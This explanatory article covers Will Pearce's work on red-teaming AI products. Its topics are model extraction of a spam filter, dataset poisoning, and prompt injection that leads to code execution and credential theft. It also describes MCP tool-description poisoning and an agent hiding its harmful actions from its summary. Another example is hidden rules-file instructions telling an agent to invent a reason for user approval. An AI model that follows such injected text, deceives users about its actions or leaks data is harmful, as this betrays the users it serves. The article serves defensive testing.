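# Will Pearce on how to red-team LLM applications and AI products

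## What does Pearce mean by red-teaming an AI product?

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Security consultants have long done this to corporate networks. Will Pearce, who led AI red teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA and now runs the security company Dreadnode, does it to products that contain machine learning. He has published most of this work with co-authors, and the ideas are theirs as much as his.

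A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to generate text in response to a prompt. An LLM application is a product built around an LLM, and it includes the model, prompts, data sources, tools, servers and users. An agent is an LLM that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal. Prompt injection is text that makes a model disregard the instructions its developer or user gave it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

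Pearce and his co-authors use AI red teaming to mean targeting the whole product and the systems used to build it. This is broader than what many people picture, which is typing clever jailbreaks into a chat window.

### From network intrusion to machine learning

Pearce came to AI from ordinary hacking. At the consultancy Silent Break Security, he carried out network operations for clients, did research and taught the Darkside Ops courses, according to InfoconDB's *Will Pearce*, a speaker biography from his next job, at Microsoft. There he was red team lead for Azure Trustworthy ML, ran attacks on AI systems belonging to Microsoft and its partners, and built tools and assessment methods for this work. By the Swiss Cyber Storm (2022) conference, he was on NVIDIA's AI Red Team. NVIDIA's *Will Pearce* lists him as a Senior Security Researcher, while SANS's *Will Pearce* lists him as the team's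 lead.

The best guess is that Pearce left NVIDIA in late 2023, but the date is uncertain. His NVIDIA author page lists a post on security training, which NVIDIA's *Posts by John Irwin* dates to 19 October 2023, and OODA Loop's *Dreadnode* gives the same year for the founding of his company. However, he could have left NVIDIA before the post appeared, or started the company before resigning. He founded it with Nick Landers, a former vice president of research at the security firm NetSPI, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*.

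### The Proofpoint email filter

Pearce and Landers had worked together long before that, at a consultancy whose clients' networks contained more and more machine learning. They began researching what this meant for their work. In *Dreadnode*, a joint interview with Decibel, one of their investors, they recalled finding "both an attack surface and a new capability". They became known for an attack on a spam filter.

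Email Protection, a product from the security company Proofpoint, scored messages for spam with a machine learning engine called MLX. It wrote details of the score into each message's headers, the lines of technical data that travel with an email. Customers liked having the scores there because software that handled the message later could use them. But if a customer had not set the product up to stop messages to nonexistent addresses early, another mail server could accept one, fail to deliver it and bounce it back to the sender with the headers still attached. An outsider who sent such a message could then see how the filter had scored it.

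With enough messages and scores, anyone can use standard machine learning to train a second model to predict the scores of the first. Pearce and Landers's code works by "stealing scored datasets" and building a "copy-cat model for abuse", according to its description, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). The copy was on their own machine, so they could take their time studying what raised or lowered a score. They then used what they had learned to write emails that the real filter would rate well.

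They called the project Proof Pudding and presented it at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the exercise to 9 September of that year. The following March, NIST added it to the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, which also lists faults in browsers and operating systems (*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020).

That is a fair place for it, because much of the fault lay outside the model. MLX worked roughly as its makers intended, but a header exposed too much information and the mail set-up sent that header back to strangers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommended that customers turn on a feature that checks whether a recipient exists, and offered an optional policy change to leave out the score headers. Neither remedy involved retraining the model. A data scientist measuring MLX's accuracy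 on a test set would never have found the leak, and a conventional penetration tester might well have noticed the header without seeing why it mattered. Finding the problem required knowing both that mail servers bounce messages and that a few thousand scores can be enough to copy a model.

Sources disagree about how much harm the attack could have done. MITRE ATLAS records that the researchers bypassed the live system. Pearce and Landers told Decibel that the work "lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked", but did not quantify its success. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low. It pointed out that the product did not use the copied score, an interim one, directly to block spam, that it refreshed its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted to each recipient. MLX also had no part in catching viruses or malware. Proofpoint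 was rating a flaw in its own product, but its points are specific and consistent with the attack having succeeded. Customers with only the old engine and a careless configuration were exposed, but the method probably posed little risk to those with the full product properly set up.

### The 2023 framework

In June 2023 Pearce and Joseph Lucas, a US Army veteran who according to NVIDIA's *Joseph Lucas* had served at Cyber Command, described their team's general approach to such systems in a post on NVIDIA's developer site. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* is the fullest early statement of that approach. It defines an ML system broadly, as any system that involves machine learning, "inclusive of the processes and systems by which models are built". That includes the web server that answers queries with the model, the store of training data, and any software that makes decisions using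 the model's output.

The framework's top level has three kinds of risk, taken from the way companies already manage security. Technical risk is the risk that a vulnerability or shortcoming lets someone compromise the system or the processes around it. Reputational risk is the risk that the model's performance or behaviour reflects badly on the organisation. Compliance risk is the risk that the system breaks a rule and brings a fine or a loss of business. Pearce and Lucas compare these to coloured lenses on one light, because a single event can involve all three. For example, a break-in through a technical flaw embarrasses the company and may also require it to notify the people whose data it lost.

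At the bottom is the work of making and running a model, which they divide into eight phases.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Meetings and discussions settle what the system should do |
| Data collection | Developers gather public and private data, and keep gathering it |
| Data processing | Developers put the data into a form that an algorithm can use |
| Model training | An algorithm produces a model from the processed data |
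| Model evaluation | Developers check accuracy, robustness, interpretability and the like |
| Model deployment | The model goes into a product, such as a web service, a vehicle or an app |
| System monitoring | Operators watch the running system, including parts unrelated to the model |
| End-of-life | The organisation retires the system properly |

Each phase depends on the one before, and the systems behind them are closely connected, so an attacker who compromises one can expect to affect others. This is the main reason a tester cannot test only the finished model. An attacker can start at any of the eight phases, and the model that users see is part of only the last few.

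The testing itself falls into four assessment phases. Reconnaissance is finding out what is there, with the techniques that MITRE catalogues for ordinary networks and for AI. Next come technical vulnerabilities, which Pearce and Lucas describe as all the traditional ones "you know and love". Model vulnerabilities are the faults that academic researchers study, and there are five:

- extraction, which means copying a model by observing its answers
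- evasion, which means crafting an input that the model misjudges
- inversion, which means reconstructing training data from the model
- membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data
- poisoning, which means corrupting what the model learns from

The last phase, harm and abuse, covers models that people can use maliciously, models that are biased, and models that do not reflect the places where they are used. Each phase could have its own specialists, though the NVIDIA team preferred to keep the skills on the same or neighbouring teams.

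Proof Pudding is a good test of the scheme, although it came four years earlier. Noticing the scores in the bounced mail was reconnaissance, and the leak was a technical vulnerability. Training the copy was extraction, and writing emails that would score well with the filter was evasion. These phases together made an attack, whereas a team that had done only one would have had just a curiosity to report.

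### Boundaries and privileges inside the pipeline

If an attacker can move from one phase to the next, it makes sense to put barriers between them, which Pearce and Lucas call security boundaries. Their example concerns how developers save models. Python programmers commonly use a format called pickle, which stores an object so that a program can load it later. Loading a pickle can also run code hidden in it. The model files of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, contain pickles, so a developer who opens a downloaded model may also run a stranger's code.

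Pearce and Lucas concede that banning pickles altogether would be safest, but a ban would annoy researchers. Their compromise is to allow pickles in development, block them everywhere else, and convert any model bound for production into a format less prone to running code. They suggest ONNX, which represents a model as a set of standard mathematical operations. A malicious pickle can still do damage on a researcher's machine under this rule, but it should get no further, and the servers that hold customers' data never load one.

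Privilege tiering applies the same thinking to access by separating tools and networks according to how much trust each one deserves, so that an attacker who gets into one does not get into the rest. It is needed because of habits that make sense in a laboratory. MLflow, which keeps track of training runs and models, had no authentication by default when Pearce and Lucas wrote, so anyone who could reach an MLflow server could try to take over the underlying machine by getting the server to load a malicious file. People often started Jupyter, the notebook program in which data scientists write and run code, with its authentication turned off. TensorBoard, which draws charts of a model's training, had no authentication at all.

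Pearce and Lucas want teams to know that TensorBoard has no password and to set their network rules so that a chart meant for five researchers can't be reached from the corporate network or the internet. They do not conclude that TensorBoard should have a password. They also suggest two-factor authentication on accounts with services such as Hugging Face, where developers share models.

The framework comes with seven short scenarios for teams to talk through, and a tester who only queried the model would miss most of the problems in them. In one, a web server running a model on protected health data is open to the internet with its debugging privileges switched on. In another, a storage folder holding production models turns out to have been public, and someone has changed the files. In a third, an unknown person is scanning the company's internal network from the server that hosts an LLM.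 Querying the model would reveal perhaps two of the seven problems: a user who reliably gets round the content filters, and a model that performs poorly in certain regions. With luck and persistence, it might also reveal personal data that slipped into a training set. To find the other four, someone would need to look at servers, storage and logs.

### A weakness in data collection

The phases before training are the easiest to forget because they are over by the time there is a product to test. Pearce had recently worked on an example from these phases. Four months before the framework appeared, he and eight co-authors, none of them from NVIDIA like him, released *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Researchers had already studied poisoning extensively and knew that corrupting 0.01% of a dataset, or even less, could plant targeted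 mistakes in a model. They had mostly assumed that an attacker could get the bad data in, and Carlini and colleagues worked out how.

The first of their two attacks works because many large image datasets contain no images. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and everyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures themselves. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anybody can register it and serve whatever they like from the old addresses. Someone training a model months later then receives a different picture from the one the maintainer looked at, which is why the paper calls this split-view poisoning.

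For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. New datasets were vulnerable too. Collecting the list of images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of them were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000.

People still download these old lists. The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the incoming requests, answering each with an error to avoid poisoning anyone's data. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. The attack can also work without control of the captions, which stay fixed in the published list. The researchers trained an image model on their own machines with 1,000 doctored pictures, 0.00025% of the data, choosing pictures whose existing captions suited the purpose. In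 60% of cases the model put the targeted image into the class they wanted. When they tried to make a safety filter flag an image as unsuitable for work, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The second attack, frontrunning, needs no purchases. Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and the snapshot process went through the articles in a documented, predictable order. An attacker could estimate when an article would be copied and edit it just beforehand. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but they would be repairing only the live page, and the snapshot would permanently keep the false version.

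Under the NVIDIA framework, poisoning is a model vulnerability, but the defenses are changes to how data is handled. Against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Against frontrunning, they proposed taking snapshots in random order or holding edits back long enough for moderators to catch malicious ones. Six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks. These checks also reject harmless changes, such as when a website resizes or re-encodes an image. The researchers found about 175 million altered images in LAION-400M within months of its release, and a strict check would have discarded those along with any poisoned ones.

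They also searched for signs that someone had already carried out the domain attack, and found none. The closest case was a single domain whose new owner was serving advertisements. The result is best read as a vulnerability that nobody is known to have exploited, which is what a red team exists to report.

### What the framework leaves to the tester

NVIDIA took this material to security professionals at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2023. It taught a two-day course and, according to NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*, gave a briefing on dataset poisoning. NVIDIA (2023) reported that the course included more than 20 notebooks of working code and 200 slides. Its modules covered assessments and each of the five model vulnerabilities, then applied all of it to large language models. Students left with a basic methodology drawn from the framework. The instructors judged that most of the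 industries represented were only beginning with machine learning and its security, so these industries probably needed an overview of the field first.

Pearce and Lucas state that the framework "does not prescribe behaviors or processes" but aims to organise them. They add that it is not specific to red teaming, which they consider a small part of a security programme. Two companies could follow it correctly while running entirely different tests. It sets no minimum number of attempts and no standard for passing, and Pearce and Lucas offer no figures to show that teams using it find more faults than other teams. They also drew their pipeline for an organisation that trains its own models. A company that rents an LLM cannot inspect how the supplier collected its data, and will have to rely on the supplier's word for several of the eight phases.

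On prompt injection, Pearce and Lucas describe developers who "clumsily" pass an LLM's output to Python commands that run text as code. They class the problem as both a model vulnerability and a technical one, and mention input validation as one layer of defence. They do not explain how to find such code in a product or how to tell whether an attacker could reach it, so the tester has to work out both.

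## How does prompt injection become a security breach?

Prompt injection becomes a breach when other software acts on what the model writes. Someone who hijacks a chatbot that can only chat just changes what it says, but if the model's output goes to a program that runs code or sends email, the attacker may be able to do those things too. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a Black Hat talk by two members of Pearce's former team at NVIDIA, named two things an attacker needs: a way to get text to the model, and something downstream that the text can trigger.

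### Why the model mixes up instructions and data

An LLM application usually sends its model the developer's instructions, the user's question and any relevant documents together as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in that sequence sets the developer's instructions apart. Developers do put markers around each part, but the model has only learned from training to respect them, and an attacker can imitate them. In an example from Lynch and Harang, a user got the model to recite its developer's instructions by typing a fake end-of-message marker followed by a new request.

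Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. LLMs have no equivalent way to separate the two. Training makes a model more likely to ignore a command in a document, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in a document, email or web page that the application will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to papers from 2022 and 2023.

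Indirect injection is usually more worrying than direct injection because the attacker doesn't need an account and the application acts with the victim's permissions. Lynch and Harang's example is an assistant that searches a worker's email. An attacker sends the worker a message containing instructions about payroll. Weeks later, the worker asks where to find payroll information. The assistant retrieves the message and asks for a username and password, which go to the attacker.

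### When the output is code

Python's `exec` command runs text as a program, and `eval` calculates the value of an expression written as text. Developers who pass an LLM's output to either one create the fault that Pearce and Lucas classed as both a model problem and a technical problem in the 2023 NVIDIA framework.

Prompt injection becomes a security breach when the model follows hostile text and the program runs whatever the model writes. This makes it both a machine learning problem and a conventional security problem. Machine learning researchers might retrain the model but leave in place the `exec` call that runs its output. A conventional tester might find `exec` but not realise that text in a stranger's spreadsheet can reach it.

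Real products had this fault, including PandasAI, which answers plain-language questions about tables of data by writing Python and running it on the computer where the tool is installed. Lynch and Harang demonstrated a prompt that made it run an attacker's code. The prompt had several layers, each meant to get past a different obstacle, such as the safety filter or PandasAI's processing of the question.

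In October 2025 the NVIDIA team, which had by then assessed dozens of AI applications, listed this first among its common findings. Developers often add `exec` to draw charts, and later use it for calculations or database queries. The team advises against using `exec`. Instead, the application should identify the intended action from the model's reply, then choose from a fixed list of permitted functions. If it must run new code, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the machine.

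A month later NVIDIA went further and called filtering insufficient for agents, because attackers can word prompts to evade the filters or misuse functions in trusted libraries. Input validation (checking text before using it) is still one layer of defence, as it was in 2023, but it should not be the only one.

### An illustration: the assistant that analyses files

In this invented example, a company gives its staff an assistant that reads an uploaded spreadsheet, writes Python to analyse it and runs the code on a company server. A buyer uploads a supplier's price list and asks for the average increase. One cell, in white text on a white background, contains instructions addressed to the assistant.

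The model reads that cell along with the others. It writes a program that calculates the average and also follows the instructions in the cell, and the interpreter, the software that executes Python, runs all of it. The program finds a database password that a developer left in the server's settings and sends it to an outside address. The buyer gets the correct average and doesn't notice the theft.

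| Step | Control | What the tester should record |
|---|---|---|
| File to model | Screening uploads catches some attacks, but nothing reliably stops this step | The file, where the text was, who could supply such a file, and whether the text reached the model |
| Model to interpreter | User approval: the assistant shows the code and waits for consent | The full prompt, the code, the model version, the number of attempts and successes, and what the approval screen showed |
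| Interpreter to credentials | A sandbox without the server's files or settings, and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires | The account that ran the code, the secrets it could read, and what each one unlocks |
| Credentials to network | Network rules that block outgoing connections except to a short approved list | The destination, whether the connection succeeded, what data left, and whether anyone received an alert |

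The tester can show all this safely with a fake password and their own receiving server. If the model refuses to cooperate, they should still test the later steps by putting the hostile program into the interpreter by hand. Otherwise one refusal could hide a sandbox that doesn't work. Lynch and Harang's version of this rule is to "assume prompt injection" and design accordingly.

The assistant's final answer is poor evidence of what it did. Most scenarios in a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues required attackers to make the assistant take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its reply. In one, attackers had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks. A tester who saved only the chat would have missed many of them, so testers need to save the tool calls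 as well.

User approval is probably the weakest control in the table. Lynch and Harang attacked Cursor, a code editor whose agent asked permission before running commands. In a project's rules file, they hid instructions in invisible characters for the agent to run a particular command and invent a reason for the user to approve it. Approval works only if users understand what they are approving, and many people who ask an assistant to analyse a spreadsheet do so because they can't read Python.

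### From a database to a network of agents

Pearce's company, Dreadnode, began with small versions of these systems on Crucible, its site of AI hacking puzzles. Pearce co-wrote *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025), which covers the site's use between February 2024 and March 2025. In many puzzles, players must extract a secret from a model's instructions, but a few puzzles connect the model to another system. In "librarian" and "popcorn", the model stands between the player and a database. In "turtle", it has access to a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. In the "brig" puzzles, players must manipulate an agent with external tools into running system commands.

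One solution to "popcorn" shows why a model is bad at controlling access to data. The model replied that it could not permit a request for a private table, then listed the table's contents, including the secret, in the same message. The refusal was only text, so it did not block access to the table. If the model's database account had lacked permission to read that table, the model would presumably have had nothing to list.

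These puzzles cover only direct injection, because the study was limited to attacks by users who could query the model. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) lists three further places to attack: an agent's use of tools, the trust between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

Trust between agents matters because one agent's output is often another's input. If a document hijacks an agent that reads incoming mail, that agent can pass the hostile text to a second agent that makes payments. The second agent may treat the text as a request from a trusted agent, so the attacker doesn't need direct contact with it.

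MCP adds another route, because the model reads each tool's written description. In an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, a malicious server offered a harmless tool that supplied a random fact each day. The server later changed the tool's description to include instructions about a separate WhatsApp tool, and the user's agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's phone number. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the user never had to approve the malicious tool, because the attack worked through the WhatsApp tool they had already approved. A tester should check whether descriptions can change after approval, and whether the user would find out.

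Dheekonda and colleagues include such attacks in their catalogue, but in their case study they tested only whether a model would produce harmful or biased content, so it provides no evidence of how well the tool attacks work. Their standard record of a finding includes the prompt, the response, a severity rating and a link to the full conversation. For a breach through a tool, a tester would also want to record the account, secrets and network destinations from the table above.

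### The NVIDIA team's advice in 2025

Pearce's former team, not Pearce, produced the October 2025 advice and the Black Hat talk. He is not on the talk's list of team members, though Lucas, his co-author on the 2023 framework, is.

The October advice covers faults that the team kept finding. The next one after `exec` is poor access control in retrieval, where an application looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Sometimes the permissions on the original documents were wrong. Other times, the application copied documents using an account that could read everything, or was slow to update when someone lost access. It is harder to control who can write to the data that the application retrieves. For example, an assistant that summarises email has to read incoming messages, and anyone can send one. The team suggests letting users exclude external messages or search them separately.

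The remaining fault is in how the application displays its answers. If a model's reply includes an image, the browser automatically fetches it from its address. An attacker can have the model add private data to that address, so the data arrives in the attacker's server logs without the user clicking anything. The team says this trick has been publicly known since mid-2023, and it was still finding vulnerable applications in 2025. One remedy is a content security policy, a setting that limits which sites the browser may load images from.

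Lynch and Harang's talk is more about design. They describe a "universal antipattern" in which a system takes in untrusted input, processes it with something an attacker can manipulate, and passes the result to a tool. They want developers to track untrusted data through the whole system and to require more human approval once it is present. Tracking the data gets harder as agents gain autonomy. In a fixed chain of model calls, a tester can trace every route in advance, but once an agent can loop, the number of possible routes grows exponentially.

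The two sources mostly agree, but the talk is stricter about links. Lynch and Harang would remove every link a model writes, while the October advice allows links if the application shows the full address first or makes the user copy it. The stricter rule is safer, but it would ruin a search assistant. Lynch and Harang also say that most AI vulnerabilities "require 'normal' ones to chain into impact", which fits how the 2023 framework classed the `exec` fault.

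### Will better models solve it?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if models learned to ignore hostile instructions, and they have improved a lot. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks per query, which lowers the failure rate to 0.21%.

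That is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. OpenAI also reported results on 1,810 attacks selected from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol. These attacks differ from those in the per-query test, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

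An indirect attack can also reach many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned web page and 0.21% of them followed its instructions, the attacker would hijack 21 agents. The real number could be much lower, because most attackers are less skilled than OpenAI's automated attacker. It could also be higher if someone found a particularly good attack.

The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues supports the same conclusion, with somewhat older models. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against all of them, at rates from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated fairly steadily, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages real attackers seldom have, so the researchers treat their rates as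 an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The risk also depends on the product around the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment in early 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. The model is now old, but the gap is a good reason to test the product as customers will use it rather than rely on the supplier's best score.

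Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warned that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated.

Each attempt is indeed less likely to succeed against newer models, and a good model may be enough protection for an assistant that can only summarise public web pages. The objection is much weaker for an assistant that can move money or delete files. Attempts also seem to be getting more common. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security company Check Point in which detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying any system where a successful injection could cause irreversible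 damage, even after a test in which 6,000 attempts failed.

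## Is testing for harmful output the same job as testing security?

They are different jobs, although one person can do both and may use the same prompts. Security red teaming checks whether an attacker can gain unauthorized access, data or control. Harm red teaming checks whether a system produces harmful, biased or abusable output, and it can find many problems in a product that nobody has broken into. In the 2023 NVIDIA framework, Pearce and Lucas gave these jobs to different specialists but kept them in one assessment.

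### Two faults that Microsoft found

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe examples of both from Microsoft's AI red team.

One product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. An attacker could upload a malicious video file that made the server send requests to the company's internal network and return details of what was there. Security testers knew about this kind of attack, called server-side request forgery, long before generative AI. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. A tester can check the fix just by uploading the same file again.

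The other product generated pictures from text. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations without giving their genders, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a female secretary doesn't show bias, since many secretaries are women, so the evidence is the pattern across all 50. Somebody has to decide whether the acceptable pattern is an even split, the real proportions in that job, or something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe no fix, and there is no single component for a developer to update.

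| | Security red teaming | Harm red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn what an attacker could reach, take or control | Learn what the system could produce that would hurt or mislead someone |
| Skills | Networks, software flaws and access control | Ethics, law and the subject at hand, such as medicine |
| Finding | A way past a boundary, which another tester can usually reproduce | Output that falls short of a standard, and how often it occurs |
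| Fix | Patch the software, remove a permission or isolate a component | Retrain the model, filter its output or change the feature |

Harm testers often have to start by agreeing on a standard to test against, whereas security testers already have one because their profession has long protected the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, published in February 2025 after Pearce had left the company, gives harm testers a "behavior contract" to test against. The contract can be explicit, as in a model's documentation, or only implied. It can cover commercial problems, such as a chatbot making promises on its owner's behalf, as well as offensive output.

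NVIDIA and Microsoft disagree about who the tester should pretend to be. NVIDIA's definition covers unwanted behaviour "under adversarial manipulation", which leaves out people who use the product normally. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it. In several operations, testers talked to a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. Microsoft's broader view is better, because a tester who only tried jailbreaks wouldn't learn how the chatbot treats such people.

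The difference between testing for harmful output and testing security is easy to miss because people use the word "attack" for both. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, found that people in the field sometimes use it for malicious acts such as gaining unauthorised access, and sometimes for any hard test of a model, including tests for bias or factual errors.

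### What Pearce and Lucas proposed

The NVIDIA framework assigns the four assessment phases by skill. Existing offensive security teams can handle reconnaissance and technical vulnerabilities, and machine learning researchers can handle model vulnerabilities. Harm and abuse suits responsible-AI teams, who look after the ethics and social effects of a company's models. The results from all four phases go into the same overall assessment.

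Pearce and Lucas preferred to keep these skills close together and called the gains in learning and effectiveness "undeniable". Their only evidence is that hackers had become authors on academic papers and data scientists were receiving CVEs, the catalogue numbers for publicly known software flaws.

This division of labour makes harm testing a full part of the work. Pearce and Lucas knew that harm-and-abuse scenarios were "foreign to many information security practitioners", and wanted technical teams to consider them while testing. Alternatively, the security team could lend its tools and expertise to the ethics team. Pearce does not appear to have distinguished the two jobs more sharply in anything he published as sole author.

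In 2023, the more common mistake was to forget security. That August, thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference signed up to attack eight language models by prompting them, for example to get a wrong answer to a maths problem. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that treating red teaming as prompting favours safety over security. CSET considered NVIDIA's approach more holistic because it covered the whole development pipeline.

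### Four cases from the tabletop list

Pearce and Lucas admit that their seven discussion scenarios are "maybe a little contrived" and say that most of them span several areas on closer inspection. The four below all do so to varying degrees.

The easiest case to classify is an LLM server that has begun scanning the company's internal network. That is a security problem. Network monitoring should catch the scan, and a red team can prepare for this case by starting with control of the server and seeing what else it can reach. But if an intruder got in through prompt injection, someone who understands the model has to help. And if the model is an agent that can run commands, it may have started the scan itself while working on a user's task, without any intruder.

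A model that performs poorly in certain regions belongs under harm and abuse, which in the framework includes models that don't reflect the places where they are used. The problem doesn't involve an attacker. A tester finds it by running the same task on data from each region and comparing the error rates. The cause could still be technical, such as one region's servers running an old version of the model. That is worth checking before anyone spends months collecting new training data.

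In the third case, someone can consistently get round the content filters even though the models are accurate and up to date. A harm tester would probably find this first, since their usual work is getting forbidden content out of a model. The bypass is a harm finding if the filter blocks insults, but a data breach if the filter is all that keeps customer records out of the replies. The repair also varies. Retraining would not fix the problem if a user is sending requests straight to the model's programming interface, where the developers never installed the filter.

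Personal data in a training set is the hardest problem to classify. A company may have already trained several models on the data when a customer asks about it. Someone should first search the dataset itself, because the models may never repeat the data when prompted. Then a security tester can try to extract the data from the models, a lawyer can work out what the company owes the customer, and researchers can advise on retraining.

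Specialists classify data extraction differently. NVIDIA's 2025 definition treats the extraction of training data as security work, while Dheekonda and colleagues, who include Pearce, list the extraction of personal information under safety, next to bias and harmful content. If a company has separate security and safety teams, each could reasonably assume that the other is handling data extraction.

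### Dreadnode's single heading

Dreadnode's 2026 documentation puts everything under one heading. Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming* covers four groups of risk:

- security, such as stolen credentials or a prompt injection that runs code
- safety, such as instructions for making weapons, or bias in hiring and lending
- trust, such as a model that is confidently wrong about medicine or law
- "uncanny-valley" risks, such as flattery, or a manner so human that users rely on the system too much

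Pearce runs the company, but his name is not on the page, so this is best read as Dreadnode's position. The position is consistent with the 2023 framework, and customers who need all these tests may well prefer to buy them together.

The groups overlap, with manipulation listed under both safety and uncanny-valley risks. The trust group also includes tests that nobody can reproduce and failure to show compliance with published standards. These are faults in how a company tests its product, so even an excellent product could have both.

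The advice on fixes is a more serious problem. Dreadnode tells customers to use their findings for "adversarial fine-tuning, input classifiers, guardrail updates", and then to test again. These measures retrain the model or screen the text around it, which makes sense for harmful answers. But the first security risk listed on the same page is prompt injection that leads to code execution, and it is better to fix that by removing or isolating the function that runs the code. A customer who followed the advice literally could train the model to resist the tester's prompts and still let an attacker with better prompts run code.

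### What the Llama Scout study says about products

The May 2026 paper by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers has a similar gap between its catalogue of attacks and its case study, which tested only for harmful and biased content. The target was Meta's 2025 model Llama Scout, with no product built around it, and most of the attacks succeeded.

Llama Scout wrote ransomware, a browser extension that steals passwords, and a command for copying the contents of a database. These are harm findings, even though they sound like security breaches. A criminal could use the code against somebody else, but during the test nobody stole a password, copied a database, or gained access to the systems running the model.

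The study does show that a determined attacker can get past Llama Scout's refusals, so a company that builds on the model should not depend on them. The company could also test its own product with the prompts that worked.

It can't show what would happen there. A product might filter the replies, refuse off-topic requests or end a conversation before a long attack can work. It might also be more dangerous than the bare model, because it can read customer records or send email. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an LLM that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another, where a failure would matter far more. They warn that attacks on a model alone may not carry over to production systems, and that testers who ignore the filters and databases around it will miss important faults. Dheekonda, who also co-wrote the Microsoft paper, must have known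 this.

The severity ratings have the same limitation. Dheekonda and colleagues calculate severity from the category of the request and how fully the model complied. Under this rule, harmful content with a score of 0.9 or more is rated critical whether or not the model is connected to anything, such as a hospital's records. A human reviewer can change the rating to account for context, and anyone assessing a product would need to.

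Llama Scout wrote a job description for a software engineer in gendered language, which the system rated as high severity. That result would interest a company that makes recruitment software, but the attack used Crescendo, a technique that escalates over several messages, and few recruiters would do that. The company would want to know what the model writes when a recruiter simply asks for a job description. Microsoft's method of running a neutral prompt 50 times would test this better and would cost little.

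The result also depends heavily on the model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests in which the data company Scale AI used 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber attacks. The leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the Llama Scout study, because the prompts and methods differ, but a high success rate against Llama Scout is weak evidence about a product built on one of the best closed models.

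Scale AI's advice also shows why Pearce and Lucas wanted the skills close together. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then having cybersecurity experts judge whether the programs are dangerous. This is a harm test because it examines what the model will do for a malicious user, but an ethics team alone might not be able to tell working ransomware from a broken imitation.

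### How wide should the test be?

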